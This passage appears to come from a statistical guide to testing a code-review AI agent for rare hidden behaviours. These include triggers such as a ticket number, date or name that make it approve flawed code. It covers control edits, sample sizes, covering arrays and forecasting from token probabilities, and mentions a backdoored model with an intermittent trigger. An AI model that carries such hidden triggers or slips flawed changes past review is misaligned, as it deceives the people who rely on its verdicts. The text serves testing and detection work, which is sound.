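A control this strict might hide real effects, so the researchers tested it on an effect they knew existed. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87 per cent of cases for the smaller Llama and 96 per cent for the larger, far above the rates for the paraphrase. As a negative check, they kept the question and made the patient one year older. For the smaller model, only one of the five measures reached the usual threshold for significance, and only barely. The larger model showed little effect. A tester of the code-review agent could run similar checks,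 using the removal of the flaw as the positive case.

A detail may still have an effect even if editing it changes the model's answers no more often than paraphrasing does. A test with 100 patient descriptions can miss a small effect. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, since rewording a symptom can make it sound more serious or the patient less reliable. Some answers would then change for good medical reasons, making the paraphrase too strict a comparison for the targeted edit. The researchers therefore describe these results as effects they could not distinguish from paraphrasing.

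### Shifts too small to cause a flip

Suppose that a new ticket number raises the probability of approval from 5 to 15 per cent. At temperature 0 the agent rejects the change both times, so the tester sees no flip even though the risk has tripled. A measure that uses the probabilities themselves can detect the shift. One such measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, with their average, M:

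JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k))

Each sum runs over the possible answers k, here "approve" and "reject". The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For the ticket number, it is about 0.02.

To compare a targeted edit with a control paraphrase, the tester measures how far the model's output on each edited version diverges from its output on the original, then subtracts the paraphrase's divergence from the targeted edit's. A positive average over many inputs means that the targeted edit changed the output more than the paraphrase did. Subtracting within each input helps because for some inputs the output changes easily under any edit, which raises both divergences.

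In simulations with effects of known size, this measure reliably detected moderate effects, while comparing flip rates did little better than chance. The difference was largest for questions that almost always had the same answer. This matters for the code-review agent because it rejects nearly all flawed changes.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence has no sign, so it does not show whether an edit made approval more or less likely. For that, *Compared to What?* uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. The researchers gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies from a dataset called Bias-in-Bios and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They estimated the effect of gender, β, from

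Δ_i = β·d_i + error

Here Δ_i is the log-odds of "professor" after a gender swap minus the log-odds after a control edit, and d_i is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. General sensitivity raises the log-odds for some inputs and lowers them for others, so it tends to cancel out of β, while a consistent bias adds up.

The estimate was about −0.5 for both models, so making a biography female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40 per cent. Yet the flip rate for the gender swap was less than 1 percentage point higher than for the paraphrase, because the models gave most answers such a high probability that a shift of this size rarely changed them. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the difference in flip rates was no longer significant for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the divergence and β were still significant. A similar shift in the code-review agent would raise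 its chance of approving a typical flawed change from 3 to about 5 per cent. A tester who counts flips at temperature 0 would probably miss this shift, but over thousands of requests the agent would approve many more flawed changes.

A targeted edit can push answers consistently in one direction even when it moves them no further than a paraphrase does. The researchers also reanalysed DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. None of the 14 demographic comparisons showed a significant difference from the paraphrase. However, the tests measured only the size or consistency of the changes, and each comparison had just 70 scenarios. The tests could miss a steady push in one direction if paraphrases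 moved answers equally far in both directions.

Probability-based measures are also limited in practice because they need the model's next-token probabilities. Many commercial models do not provide these, and they reveal little about the verdict if the agent writes a page of reasoning first. In either case, the tester has to estimate the approval rate from repeated runs. These estimates contain sampling noise, so two groups of runs will usually differ a little even if the edit had no effect.

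### Changes that cancel out in the average

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, dealt with this noise while testing a much larger irrelevant edit. They generated 10,000 meaningless words of three to eight random letters, removed any that resembled common English, and joined the rest into ten contexts of about 10,000 tokens each. They placed these contexts before questions from four benchmarks. At temperature 1, each of eight models answered every question 20 times without a context and twice with each of the ten contexts.

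For each question i, they calculated Δ_i, the share of correct answers with a context minus the share without one. The average of Δ_i is the usual change in accuracy. They measured instability as the average of |Δ_i|, which counts improvements as well as losses.

Suppose a context raises accuracy by 40 percentage points on five questions out of 100, lowers it by 40 points on another five and has no effect on the rest. Average accuracy does not change, but the instability is 4 points. The real results followed this pattern. The 10 per cent of questions that improved most and the 10 per cent that worsened most accounted for 88.3 per cent of all the change.

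Even if the contexts had no effect, chance differences between the two sets of 20 answers would make the instability greater than zero. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing both sets from the answers given without a context. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average from the measured instability. The table shows the results for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, in percentage points.

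| Model | Change in average accuracy | Measured instability | Expected from noise alone | Instability after subtraction | Loss on the worst tenth of questions, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
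| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but it lost about 20 points on its worst tenth of questions. Across all four benchmarks, instability reached 13.6 points and the loss on the worst tenth reached 53.2. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, nearly half of the measured instability was noise, so a tester who did not subtract it would have reported about twice the real figure.

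These models answered with little or no reasoning, which probably made them less stable. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. The tester should therefore allow the code-review agent as much reasoning in the test as it is allowed in normal use.

The choice of irrelevant text also affects the result. Contexts of only 10 tokens caused measurable instability, but for GPT-5.4 the questions they affected were almost unrelated to those affected by 10,000 tokens. The questions affected by random web pages, earlier questions and nonsense words also overlapped only partly. For the code-review agent, a single fixed sentence may affect some pages and not others for no obvious reason, so it is better to average over several sentences.

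### Separating a name from a gender word

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five models to rate the urgency of emergency patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5, using 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed only in the patient's first name and gender. At temperature 0, the two ratings differed in 9.9 to 43.8 per cent of pairs, depending on the model.

To measure noise, they ran 500 descriptions twice through Gemini 3 Flash. The ratings differed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs, or 0.4 per cent. But they ran this check on only one model, and through a different hosting service from the main test, so the figure is only a rough guide for Gemini and gives little evidence about the other four models.

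Another part of the study can fill this gap. To reduce bias, Young and Matthews also removed the name, age and gender from every description and replaced pronouns with "they". The two descriptions in a pair differed only in name and gender, so this should make them identical, and running both should be equivalent to running the same description twice. The last two columns show the number of flips in which the model rated the woman as less urgent, divided by the number in which it rated the man as less urgent.

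| Model | Flips after name and gender swap (%) | Flips between identical texts (%) | Woman-to-man ratio after swap | Ratio for identical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7 | 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9 | 4.8 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8 | 63.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

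Young and Matthews conclude that all five models react to gender more than random variation would explain. Repeated runs on identical texts support this for Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano, but for the other three models they produced about as many flips as swapping the gender did, or more. The comparison is imperfect because a case without the patient's age may be harder to rate, and so less stable.

DeepSeek still reacts to gender, as the direction of its flips shows. Identical texts produced equal numbers of flips in each direction, but after the gender swap, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about two-thirds of flips. Among patients with chest pain, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 flips and the man in 10. A tester who compared only the flip rates, 12.0 and 11.9 per cent, would have concluded that gender had no effect.

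The swap changed both the name and the gender word, so either could have caused this. Young and Matthews tested them separately. One edit changed "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and another replaced Keisha with Aaliyah, a name from the same gender and racial group. For DeepSeek, the ratio was 1.57 when only the gender word changed and 1.02 when only the name changed. The gender word therefore had an effect on its own, and a name that matched the new gender seems to have strengthened it.

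For Gemini, neither change alone put women at a disadvantage, which suggests that only the combination does. However, the separate tests used a different hosting service from the main run and produced more flips than the full swap did (about 19 per cent, compared with 11.7), so part of the difference may come from the service.

The same-group swap is also a useful control for the code-review agent. If replacing "Dana Meyer" with another name from the same group flips the verdict as often as replacing it with a name from a different group, and neither swap shifts the results towards one verdict, the agent is probably reacting to any change of name rather than to what the name suggests about the author.

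### What the paraphrase control can hide

The definition of an input-keyed rule implies that this control can miss one, though none of these studies tested that. If the rule depends on the page's wording, a paraphrase produces a new arbitrary outcome, just as a new ticket number does. The two edits will then cause equally many flips, and the tester may dismiss the result as general sensitivity.

Suppose again that the agent approves 2 per cent of flawed changes, so two independent verdicts differ 3.9 per cent of the time. The table gives the expected share of pairs with different verdicts, assuming the paraphrase leaves the ticket number unchanged.

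| What decides the outcome | Exact repeat | New random ticket number | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling randomness, with the same 2% chance for every input | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| A rule based only on the ticket number | 0% | 3.9% | 0% |
| A rule based on the whole text | 0% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The paraphrase works well as a control for a rule that uses only the ticket number, because rewording the description doesn't change the outcome. For a rule based on the whole text, the difference between the two edits' flip rates is zero, the same as for sampling randomness alone. Repeated runs of the unedited input distinguish these two cases, so the tester should report all three flip rates, not just the difference between the edits.

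Rerunning the agent on the same page cannot tell a rule based on the whole text from general sensitivity, because in both cases the verdict may stay the same until someone edits the page. This matters because general sensitivity mostly affects verdicts on borderline flaws, while a rule could make the agent approve an obvious flaw.

Varying the size of the edit can help distinguish a rule from general sensitivity. Flips from general sensitivity tend to increase as the tester rewords more of the page, as they did in Llama 3.1 8B. Under a rule based on the whole text, changing one word could cause as many flips as a complete rewrite. Running each variant several times can also help. Under general sensitivity, many of the pages that flip should have approval rates between 0 and 1, at least at the temperature used in practice. Under a rule, the rate should jump from 0 to 1. No experiment has yet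 shown how reliable these tests are.

Ordinary models show changes that look arbitrary but are repeatable. Zhang and colleagues randomly split each model's runs into two halves and calculated how the nonsense contexts affected each question in each half. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between the two halves was 0.73. Between different models it was 0.00, and a question's ambiguity did not predict whether its accuracy would change. Each model had its own stable set of affected questions. These tended to be questions on which the model was already unsure without a context, though the link was modest and did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall. Because the effects were averaged over ten contexts, they do not show that any model follows a rule that determines each outcome. But they suggest that some of what a paraphrase control subtracts as general sensitivity is a stable reaction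 to particular inputs.

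## How many variants to run

Control edits help a tester interpret flips, but a small test may produce none if the behaviour is rare. The number of runs needed depends on how rare the behaviour is and whether the tester uses them for new inputs or repeats.

### The chance of seeing at least one case

Suppose the tester draws n inputs independently and at random from the population of requests, and runs each one once. Each run has a probability p of showing the behaviour and 1 − p of not showing it. The chance that all n runs miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one case is

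1 − (1 − p)^n

For this to reach 95 per cent, (1 − p)^n must be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the tester needs roughly 3/p runs. The figures in the table come from these formulas, not from an experiment.

| Behaviour rate p | Runs for a 90% chance | Runs for a 95% chance | Runs for a 99% chance | Shortcut 3/p |
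|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 30,000 |
| One in a million | 2,302,584 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 3,000,000 |

Testing 10,000 inputs for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs gives a 63 per cent chance of seeing it. The number of runs needed for a 95 per cent chance is about 3 divided by the behaviour's rate, or 30,000 in this case. The 3 becomes 2.3 for a 90 per cent chance and 4.6 for 99 per cent. Drug researchers use the same arithmetic to estimate the highest plausible risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. For a trial of n people, the "rule of 3" described in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* puts the upper 95 per cent limit on that risk at 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends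 a formula that also works at other confidence levels.

The formula holds even if some inputs are much riskier than others, because p is the average of their rates. But p refers to the population the tester samples from, so if the tester spreads ticket numbers evenly and real ones cluster, the rate in the test may differ from the rate in use.

### How much of the variation lies between inputs

Repeating an input is less useful than testing a new one when each input tends to give the same outcome every time. We can measure this tendency by splitting the total variation, p(1 − p), into variation between repeats of the same input and variation between inputs.

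The between-input share, s, is the variance of p_x divided by the total:

s = variance of p_x / p(1 − p)

It is 1 under a pure input-keyed rule, and 0 if sampling randomness alone decides the outcome and every input has the same rate.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies this division to benchmark scores and points out that averaging over repeats reduces only the variation between repeats. With N inputs and K repeats of each, the variance of the estimated behaviour rate is

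p(1 − p)/N × [s + (1 − s)/K]

More repeats shrink the second term in the brackets but leave the first unchanged. For example, 1,000 inputs with 30 repeats each give the precision of 30,000 independent runs if s is 0, about 7,700 if s is 0.1, and only 1,000 if s is 1.

The tester can estimate s by running each input in a random sample twice. The two runs of an input disagree with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − s), so for a given p, fewer disagreements mean a larger s.

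Experiments have found that language models' answers vary both between equivalent wordings of a question and between repeated runs of the same wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four models on about 400 questions from three benchmarks. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and the models answered each wording five times at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers were more likely to differ in correctness if they came from different wordings than if they came from the same one. For Qwen-3 8B on one benchmark, the answers differed 17.2 per cent of the time between wordings and 6.6 per cent within a wording, which implies that about 60 per cent of the variation in its answers to a given question came from the wording. In the remaining combination, the model answered only about 1 per cent of the questions correctly. With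 so few correct answers, a test of this size would probably have missed an effect of wording, and it would have the same difficulty with a rare behaviour.

The share of variation that comes from repeats also depends on the settings. When Wang compared pairs of models on a coding benchmark, variation between repeats was larger at temperature 0.8 and variation between questions was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1 per cent of the variation in its results to repeats, but this may understate their effect, because the figure seems to count only shifts that affect a whole rerun of the benchmark. Random changes in individual answers would probably fall into the quarter of the variation that the study could not explain.

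In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark through Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate run. The share of unsafe answers was almost the same, at 7.50 and 7.54 per cent, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. The extra repeats therefore added little to the estimated rate of unsafe answers, but they revealed many more prompts that could produce one.

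Their counts also show roughly whether the variation came from the prompts or from chance, although they do not make this comparison themselves. If every prompt had the same 7.5 per cent chance of an unsafe answer on each repeat, about 1,840 prompts should have produced at least one in five repeats. If each prompt always gave the same outcome, only about 430 should have. The actual figure was 771, between the two, so both the prompt and chance affected the outcome. But the prompts asked for different things, so the differences between them need not have come from irrelevant details. Some answers may also have been wrongly counted as unsafe, because they were judged by another language model, which agreed with a human on 80 per cent of a sample of 200.

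### New inputs or repeats

Suppose a tester can do 30,000 runs and wants to find a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 0.01 per cent. The table compares several ways of dividing the runs, again using calculated figures. In the last column, one input in 5,000 produces the behaviour 50 per cent of the time and the others never do, so the overall rate is still 0.01 per cent.

| Inputs × repeats | Chance of a case: sampling randomness | Chance of a case: input-keyed rule | Chance of a case: one input in 5,000 shows it half the time |
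|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 × 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 15,000 × 2 | 95% | 78% | 89% |
| 3,000 × 10 | 95% | 26% | 45% |
| 1,000 × 30 | 95% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 100 × 300 | 95% | 1% | 2% |

With 1,000 inputs repeated 30 times each, the tester is very likely to catch sampling randomness but has only a 9.5 per cent chance of catching a rule triggered by one input in 10,000. That is the chance that at least one of the 1,000 inputs triggers the rule (1 − 0.9999^1000), and repeating the inputs does not raise it. Using 30,000 different inputs gives a 95 per cent chance of catching either.

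Running K different inputs once each is at least as likely to find a first case of a behaviour as running one randomly chosen input K times. If input x produces the behaviour at rate p_x, the behaviour is absent from all K repeats with probability (1 − p_x)^K. Averaged over all inputs, this is at least (1 − p)^K, the probability that it is absent from K different inputs, where p is the average rate. The two are equal only when K is 1 or all inputs have the same rate. A tester who does not know what causes a behaviour should therefore run each input once and use as many inputs as the budget allows.

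Repeats make more sense when new inputs take a lot of work to prepare. An engineer may need an hour to prepare a realistic page with a recognisable security flaw, but almost no time to run it again. The tester can change irrelevant details of the page, such as a ticket number, before each repeat. This takes no more work than an exact repeat, and it may reveal that the model's behaviour depends on those details, which an exact repeat could not.

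A few exact repeats are still useful for measuring how much the outcomes vary. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of each task give the same result, one run per task gives the exact overall score, but the tester cannot know this without repeating some tasks. With a budget of 1,100 runs, Cheng and colleagues ran every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. At the same confidence level, this gave narrower ranges for the score than picking runs at random in 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6 per cent. The method is less useful for very rare behaviour, because the behaviour will be absent from both runs in nearly every pair, whatever its cause.

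### Matched pairs do not find rare cases faster

Running matched pairs, such as two copies of a page with different ticket numbers, is not the quickest way to find a hidden input-keyed rule, even though the test looks for flips.

Suppose the agent's rule uses the ticket number, and the tester replaces the number with a new random one. The agent then approves each of the two pages independently with probability p, so the chance that its decision flips is 2p(1 − p).

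At an approval rate p of 0.01 per cent, about 0.02 per cent of matched pairs, or one in 5,000, reveal a case. The probability that two unrelated pages contain at least one approval is 2p − p², which is practically the same. A tester with 30,000 runs therefore has a 95 per cent chance of finding a case, whether the runs form 15,000 matched pairs or use 30,000 unrelated pages.

A pair is even less likely to show a flip if the rule also depends on text that the two pages share, because their outcomes will then tend to agree. A correlation of r between the outcomes reduces the chance of a flip to 2p(1 − p)(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the expected number of flips.

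Pairing becomes useful once the tester has found an approved page. Changing a detail the rule uses will almost always get that page rejected, because approvals are so rare, while changing a detail the rule ignores will leave it approved. Each comparison then gives evidence about what caused the approval, whereas two pages chosen at random will almost always both be rejected.

Pairing also helps a tester measure differences in more common behaviour, because it removes differences in difficulty between pages. In an example by Wang, two models each solve about half of 164 coding problems. If they answer separate sets of problems, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If they answer the same problems and the tester averages over repeats, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

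### Finding a fixed trigger

A fixed trigger depends on values that the tester can list, so a planned test can find it in fewer runs than a random one. If the agent approves flawed changes on only one day of the week, seven runs, one for each day, will include that day. A tester who picks days at random needs 20 runs for a 95 per cent chance of including it. Finding a single date in a year takes 365 planned runs, or 1,092 random ones for the same 95 per cent chance.

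Combinations are harder to cover because their number grows quickly. Ten details with two values each have 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. *TestifAI* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to assume that most failures involve only a few details and to cover every combination of values within each small set of details. Testers do this with a covering array, a table with one column per detail and one row per test. NIST, the American standards institute, defines a covering array of strength t as one in which, for any t columns, every possible combination of their values appears in at least one row.

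For ten two-valued details, six rows are enough to include every pair of values:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
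| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose detail 1 is the layout (0 for one column, 1 for two) and detail 3 is the year (0 for 2026, 1 for 2027). Rows 2 and 3 have a two-column layout with 2027, row 4 has two columns with 2026, row 6 has one column with 2027, and rows 1 and 5 have one column with 2026. All four combinations therefore appear, as they do for any other two details.

The array follows a construction in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011). The first row contains only zeros, which gives every two columns the pair (0, 0). Each column has three ones in the remaining five rows. There are ten ways to choose three rows out of five, and each column uses a different one. Any two of these choices share at least one row, which gives (1, 1). Because the choices differ, each column also has a one where the other has a zero, which gives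 (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The table of smallest known arrays by Lawrence and colleagues confirms that six rows are the minimum for covering every pair of values. For ten details, the table lists an array of 12 rows that covers every combination of three values and one of 24 rows that covers every combination of four. For combinations of six, the smallest known array has 116 rows, and the minimum is at least 96.

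Details with more values need larger arrays. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives an example with 20 inputs that each have 10 values. Covering every pair of values takes at least 100 tests, and one program generated a set of 180 that does so. Covering every combination of values for any four inputs could take 20,000.

Covering arrays are most useful for values that rarely occur together. A large random sample will contain most small combinations if it uses each detail's values equally often. But if two unusual company names each appear independently in one request in 1,000, they will appear together in only one in a million. A random sample would need about 3 million requests to have a 95 per cent chance of containing a request with both names, whereas a covering array is built to include one.

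### How many details a trigger involves

In ordinary software, most known failures involve few factors. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of 109 medical device recalls in which testing all pairs of settings could have revealed 97 per cent of the faults. The most complex fault required four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of documented failures, and none needed more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, but warns that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

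This evidence is limited even for ordinary software. The medical study left out 233 recalls because their reports lacked enough information, and complicated faults may be harder to document. Kuhn and colleagues also say that the approach suits details with few possible values and may work less well when a failure depends on a sequence of events. A ticket number has thousands of possible values, and an input-keyed rule may use all of its digits, so covering pairs of values would not find such a rule.

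Evidence from models that answer questions about images is less encouraging. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) altered the image, the text or both in 1,500 questions. They used five kinds of image damage, such as blur, and five kinds of small text edit, such as typing errors, each at four strengths, which gave 400 combined edits per question. They then checked whether a combination made a model fail questions it had answered correctly in the original and after each edit on its own.

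A covering array of 25 combinations, which included every pair of values among the kinds and strengths, found only 51 to 57 per cent of the questions that failed under some combination, depending on the model. Twenty-five random combinations found 40 to 46 per cent. Running the strongest edits first found 61 to 68 per cent, and starting with the combinations that had most often broken the other three models found 66 to 80 per cent. Many failures needed two particular edits, each at a particular strength, so they depended on four factors rather than two. The results may not carry over to changes in a ticket number or a name, because the models had at most 8 billion parameters and blur can remove useful information. They are still a reason to test more than pairs and to reuse combinations that exposed problems in an earlier version of a model.

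A covering array also assumes that a trigger works every time, but some do not, including the switch in Betley and colleagues' Terminator model. If a trigger works half the time, five runs all miss it with probability 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. Five runs are enough for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, while four give just under 94. A trigger that works 20 per cent of the time needs 14 runs for the same 95 per cent chance. It is better to use a different page for each run than to repeat one page, in case the trigger works only on some pages.

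### Why one task cannot stand in for others

A program can produce thousands of variants of one page in a minute, so a test can easily include many runs but few tasks. The detection formula does not apply to such a sample in the same way, because all the variants contain the same flaw.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates variation between items, between variants of the prompt and between repeats. In a simplified version, a test with T tasks, V variants of each and K repeats of each variant estimates the behaviour rate with a variance of

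A/T + B/(T·V) + C/(T·V·K)

where A, B and C are the variation between tasks, between variants of a task and between repeats. With one task, the first term is A however many variants the tester runs.

Suppose the agent can recognise all the flaws in a collection but approves variants of only one flawed change in 100. A tester who runs 3,000 variants of a single change has a 1 per cent chance of having picked such a change. Spreading the same 3,000 runs over 300 changes, with 10 variants of each, raises the chance of including at least one to 95 per cent.

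Wan and Wang's results show such clustering. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly both in their original form and after each edit on its own. Only about 0.5 per cent of combined edits caused a failure on these questions, but 29 per cent of the questions failed under at least one of the 400 combinations. About 22 per cent failed under two or more, compared with the 5 per cent expected if every question had the same failure rate. When Wan and Wang reran the failures on the two Qwen models, about 90 per cent recurred, while fewer than 1 per cent of comparable correct answers became failures. A tester who studied one question in depth would probably have chosen one that never failed, and would have learned nothing about the others.

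### A budget for the code-review agent

Suppose the company has 600 different flawed changes, collected from its past repairs, and can do 5,000 runs. The division below is an example, and another company might reasonably choose different numbers.

| Purpose | Design | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a first case | 600 flawed changes × 5 variants, run once each | 3,000 |
| Measure variation between repeats | A second run of 300 randomly chosen inputs | 300 |
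| Measure general sensitivity | A matched paraphrase of the same 300 inputs | 300 |
| Look for unusual triggers | 24-row covering array × 5 flawed changes | 120 |
| Check that the agent approves sound code | 100 changes with the flaw removed | 100 |
| Investigate anything found | Held in reserve | 1,180 |

In the main sample, every variant gets a new author, date and ticket number. The tester spreads weekdays and layouts evenly, so each weekday appears in about 430 runs and each of four layouts in 750. If one weekday triggered a change in behaviour only half the time, the change would still show up many times, so the tester doesn't need separate runs for these details.

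If approval depends on the ticket number or on sampling randomness, the 3,000 runs have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one approval when the true rate is 0.1 per cent. If approval depends on the code change and is the same for all five variants, the runs count as only 600 independent inputs. The chance then falls to 45 per cent, and reaches 95 per cent only if the true rate is at least 0.5 per cent. Testing more flawed changes would raise this chance, but adding variants would not.

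Repeating the 300 runs is informative only if approvals are fairly common. If the model approves 2 per cent of the time, the tester should see about 12 disagreements between the first and second runs if approvals are due to sampling randomness, and none if they follow an input-keyed rule. At an approval rate of 0.1 per cent, sampling randomness would produce only 0.6 disagreements on average, so seeing none would be little evidence of an input-keyed rule.

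The covering array tests ten features that would be rare in real traffic, such as a placeholder author, a competitor's name or a date several years ahead. For any four of these features, the 24 rows include every combination of present and absent. Running each row on five changes gives a 97 per cent chance of catching a trigger that consists of up to four features and works half the time.

If the main sample produces approvals, the tester can use part of the reserve to look for more among similar pages. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to rank prompts that had caused no failure in five repeats by how likely they were to fail later, using the text of the prompts and the failures seen elsewhere. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25 per cent of the prompts that later failed for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 19 per cent for Gemma 3n E4B. For Qwen, picking the prompts most similar to known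 failures worked almost as well.

The budget is too small to detect much rarer behaviour reliably. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, the main sample has at best a 26 per cent chance of containing a case, and spending the whole reserve on new inputs would raise this only to 34 per cent. Detecting behaviour that rare takes either about 30,000 different inputs or a method that does not depend on counting cases.

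## When the behaviour is too rare to count

If the agent approves one flawed change in a million, a tester needs about 3 million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. Replaying real traffic does not remove the problem. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method runs past conversations through a new model, but OpenAI considers targeted tests better for severe behaviour that is very rare.

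If a tester only counts outcomes, a rejection counts the same whether the agent had a one in 50 chance of approving the change or a one in a billion chance. A tester who can measure that chance learns something from each run, even if the agent never approves a flawed change.

### Reading the probability in one pass

Suppose the code-review agent gives its verdict in a single token. The tester can then find the approval rate for a page in one pass, because the model computes a probability even for a verdict it does not produce. If "approve" has a probability of 0.0001, the tester can read that number directly. A tester who counted approvals instead would need to run the page about 30,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and about a million times to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent.

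A longer answer also takes only one pass, because the model can process the complete text and give the probability of each token given the ones before it. The tester multiplies these probabilities. If the answer "change approved" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.05, its probability is again 0.0001. The tester should calculate the probabilities at the temperature the company uses, and check whether the software discards unlikely tokens before sampling, which could make the true rate zero.

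Some services don't provide these probabilities, and others list only the few most likely tokens, which may leave out a rare verdict. The agent can also express one decision in many ways, such as "approved", "no problems found" or "ready to merge". No list of these wordings will be complete, so adding up their probabilities gives only a minimum for the approval rate.

Reasoning causes more trouble, since the agent may settle on a verdict before it writes one. The approval rate for page x is then

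p_x = Σ P(r) · P(approve | r)

where the sum runs over every piece of reasoning r that the agent could write. Say that in one run out of 10,000 the reasoning concludes that the flaw is acceptable, after which approval is almost certain. After any other reasoning, approval has a probability of one in a billion. The true rate is 0.0001, but a tester who reads the probability after one ordinary piece of reasoning will get one in a billion. Averaging over many runs helps only if one of them contains the rare reasoning, so the tester is back to counting. Telling the agent to answer immediately would make the rate readable, but that agent might behave differently from the one the company uses.

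### Forecasting the highest rates from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. They measured p_x, which they call the elicitation probability, for each input in a small test. From these values they forecast the highest p_x among a much larger number of inputs. The method has four steps:

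1. For every input, calculate the score ψ = −ln(−ln p_x). The score rises with p_x but has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate.
2. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of inputs scored at least that high. In a test of 1,000 inputs, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is that share and a and b are constants.
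4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of inputs expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues argue that the scores should follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line on this scale.

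In this made-up example, the tester measures the code-review agent's approval rate on 1,000 pages to get the first two rows of the table, then extends the line to get the rest.

| Share of pages with at least this rate | Score | Approval rate p_x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.2 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.9 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.6 | 0.007 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.3 | 0.03 |
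| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 0.07 |

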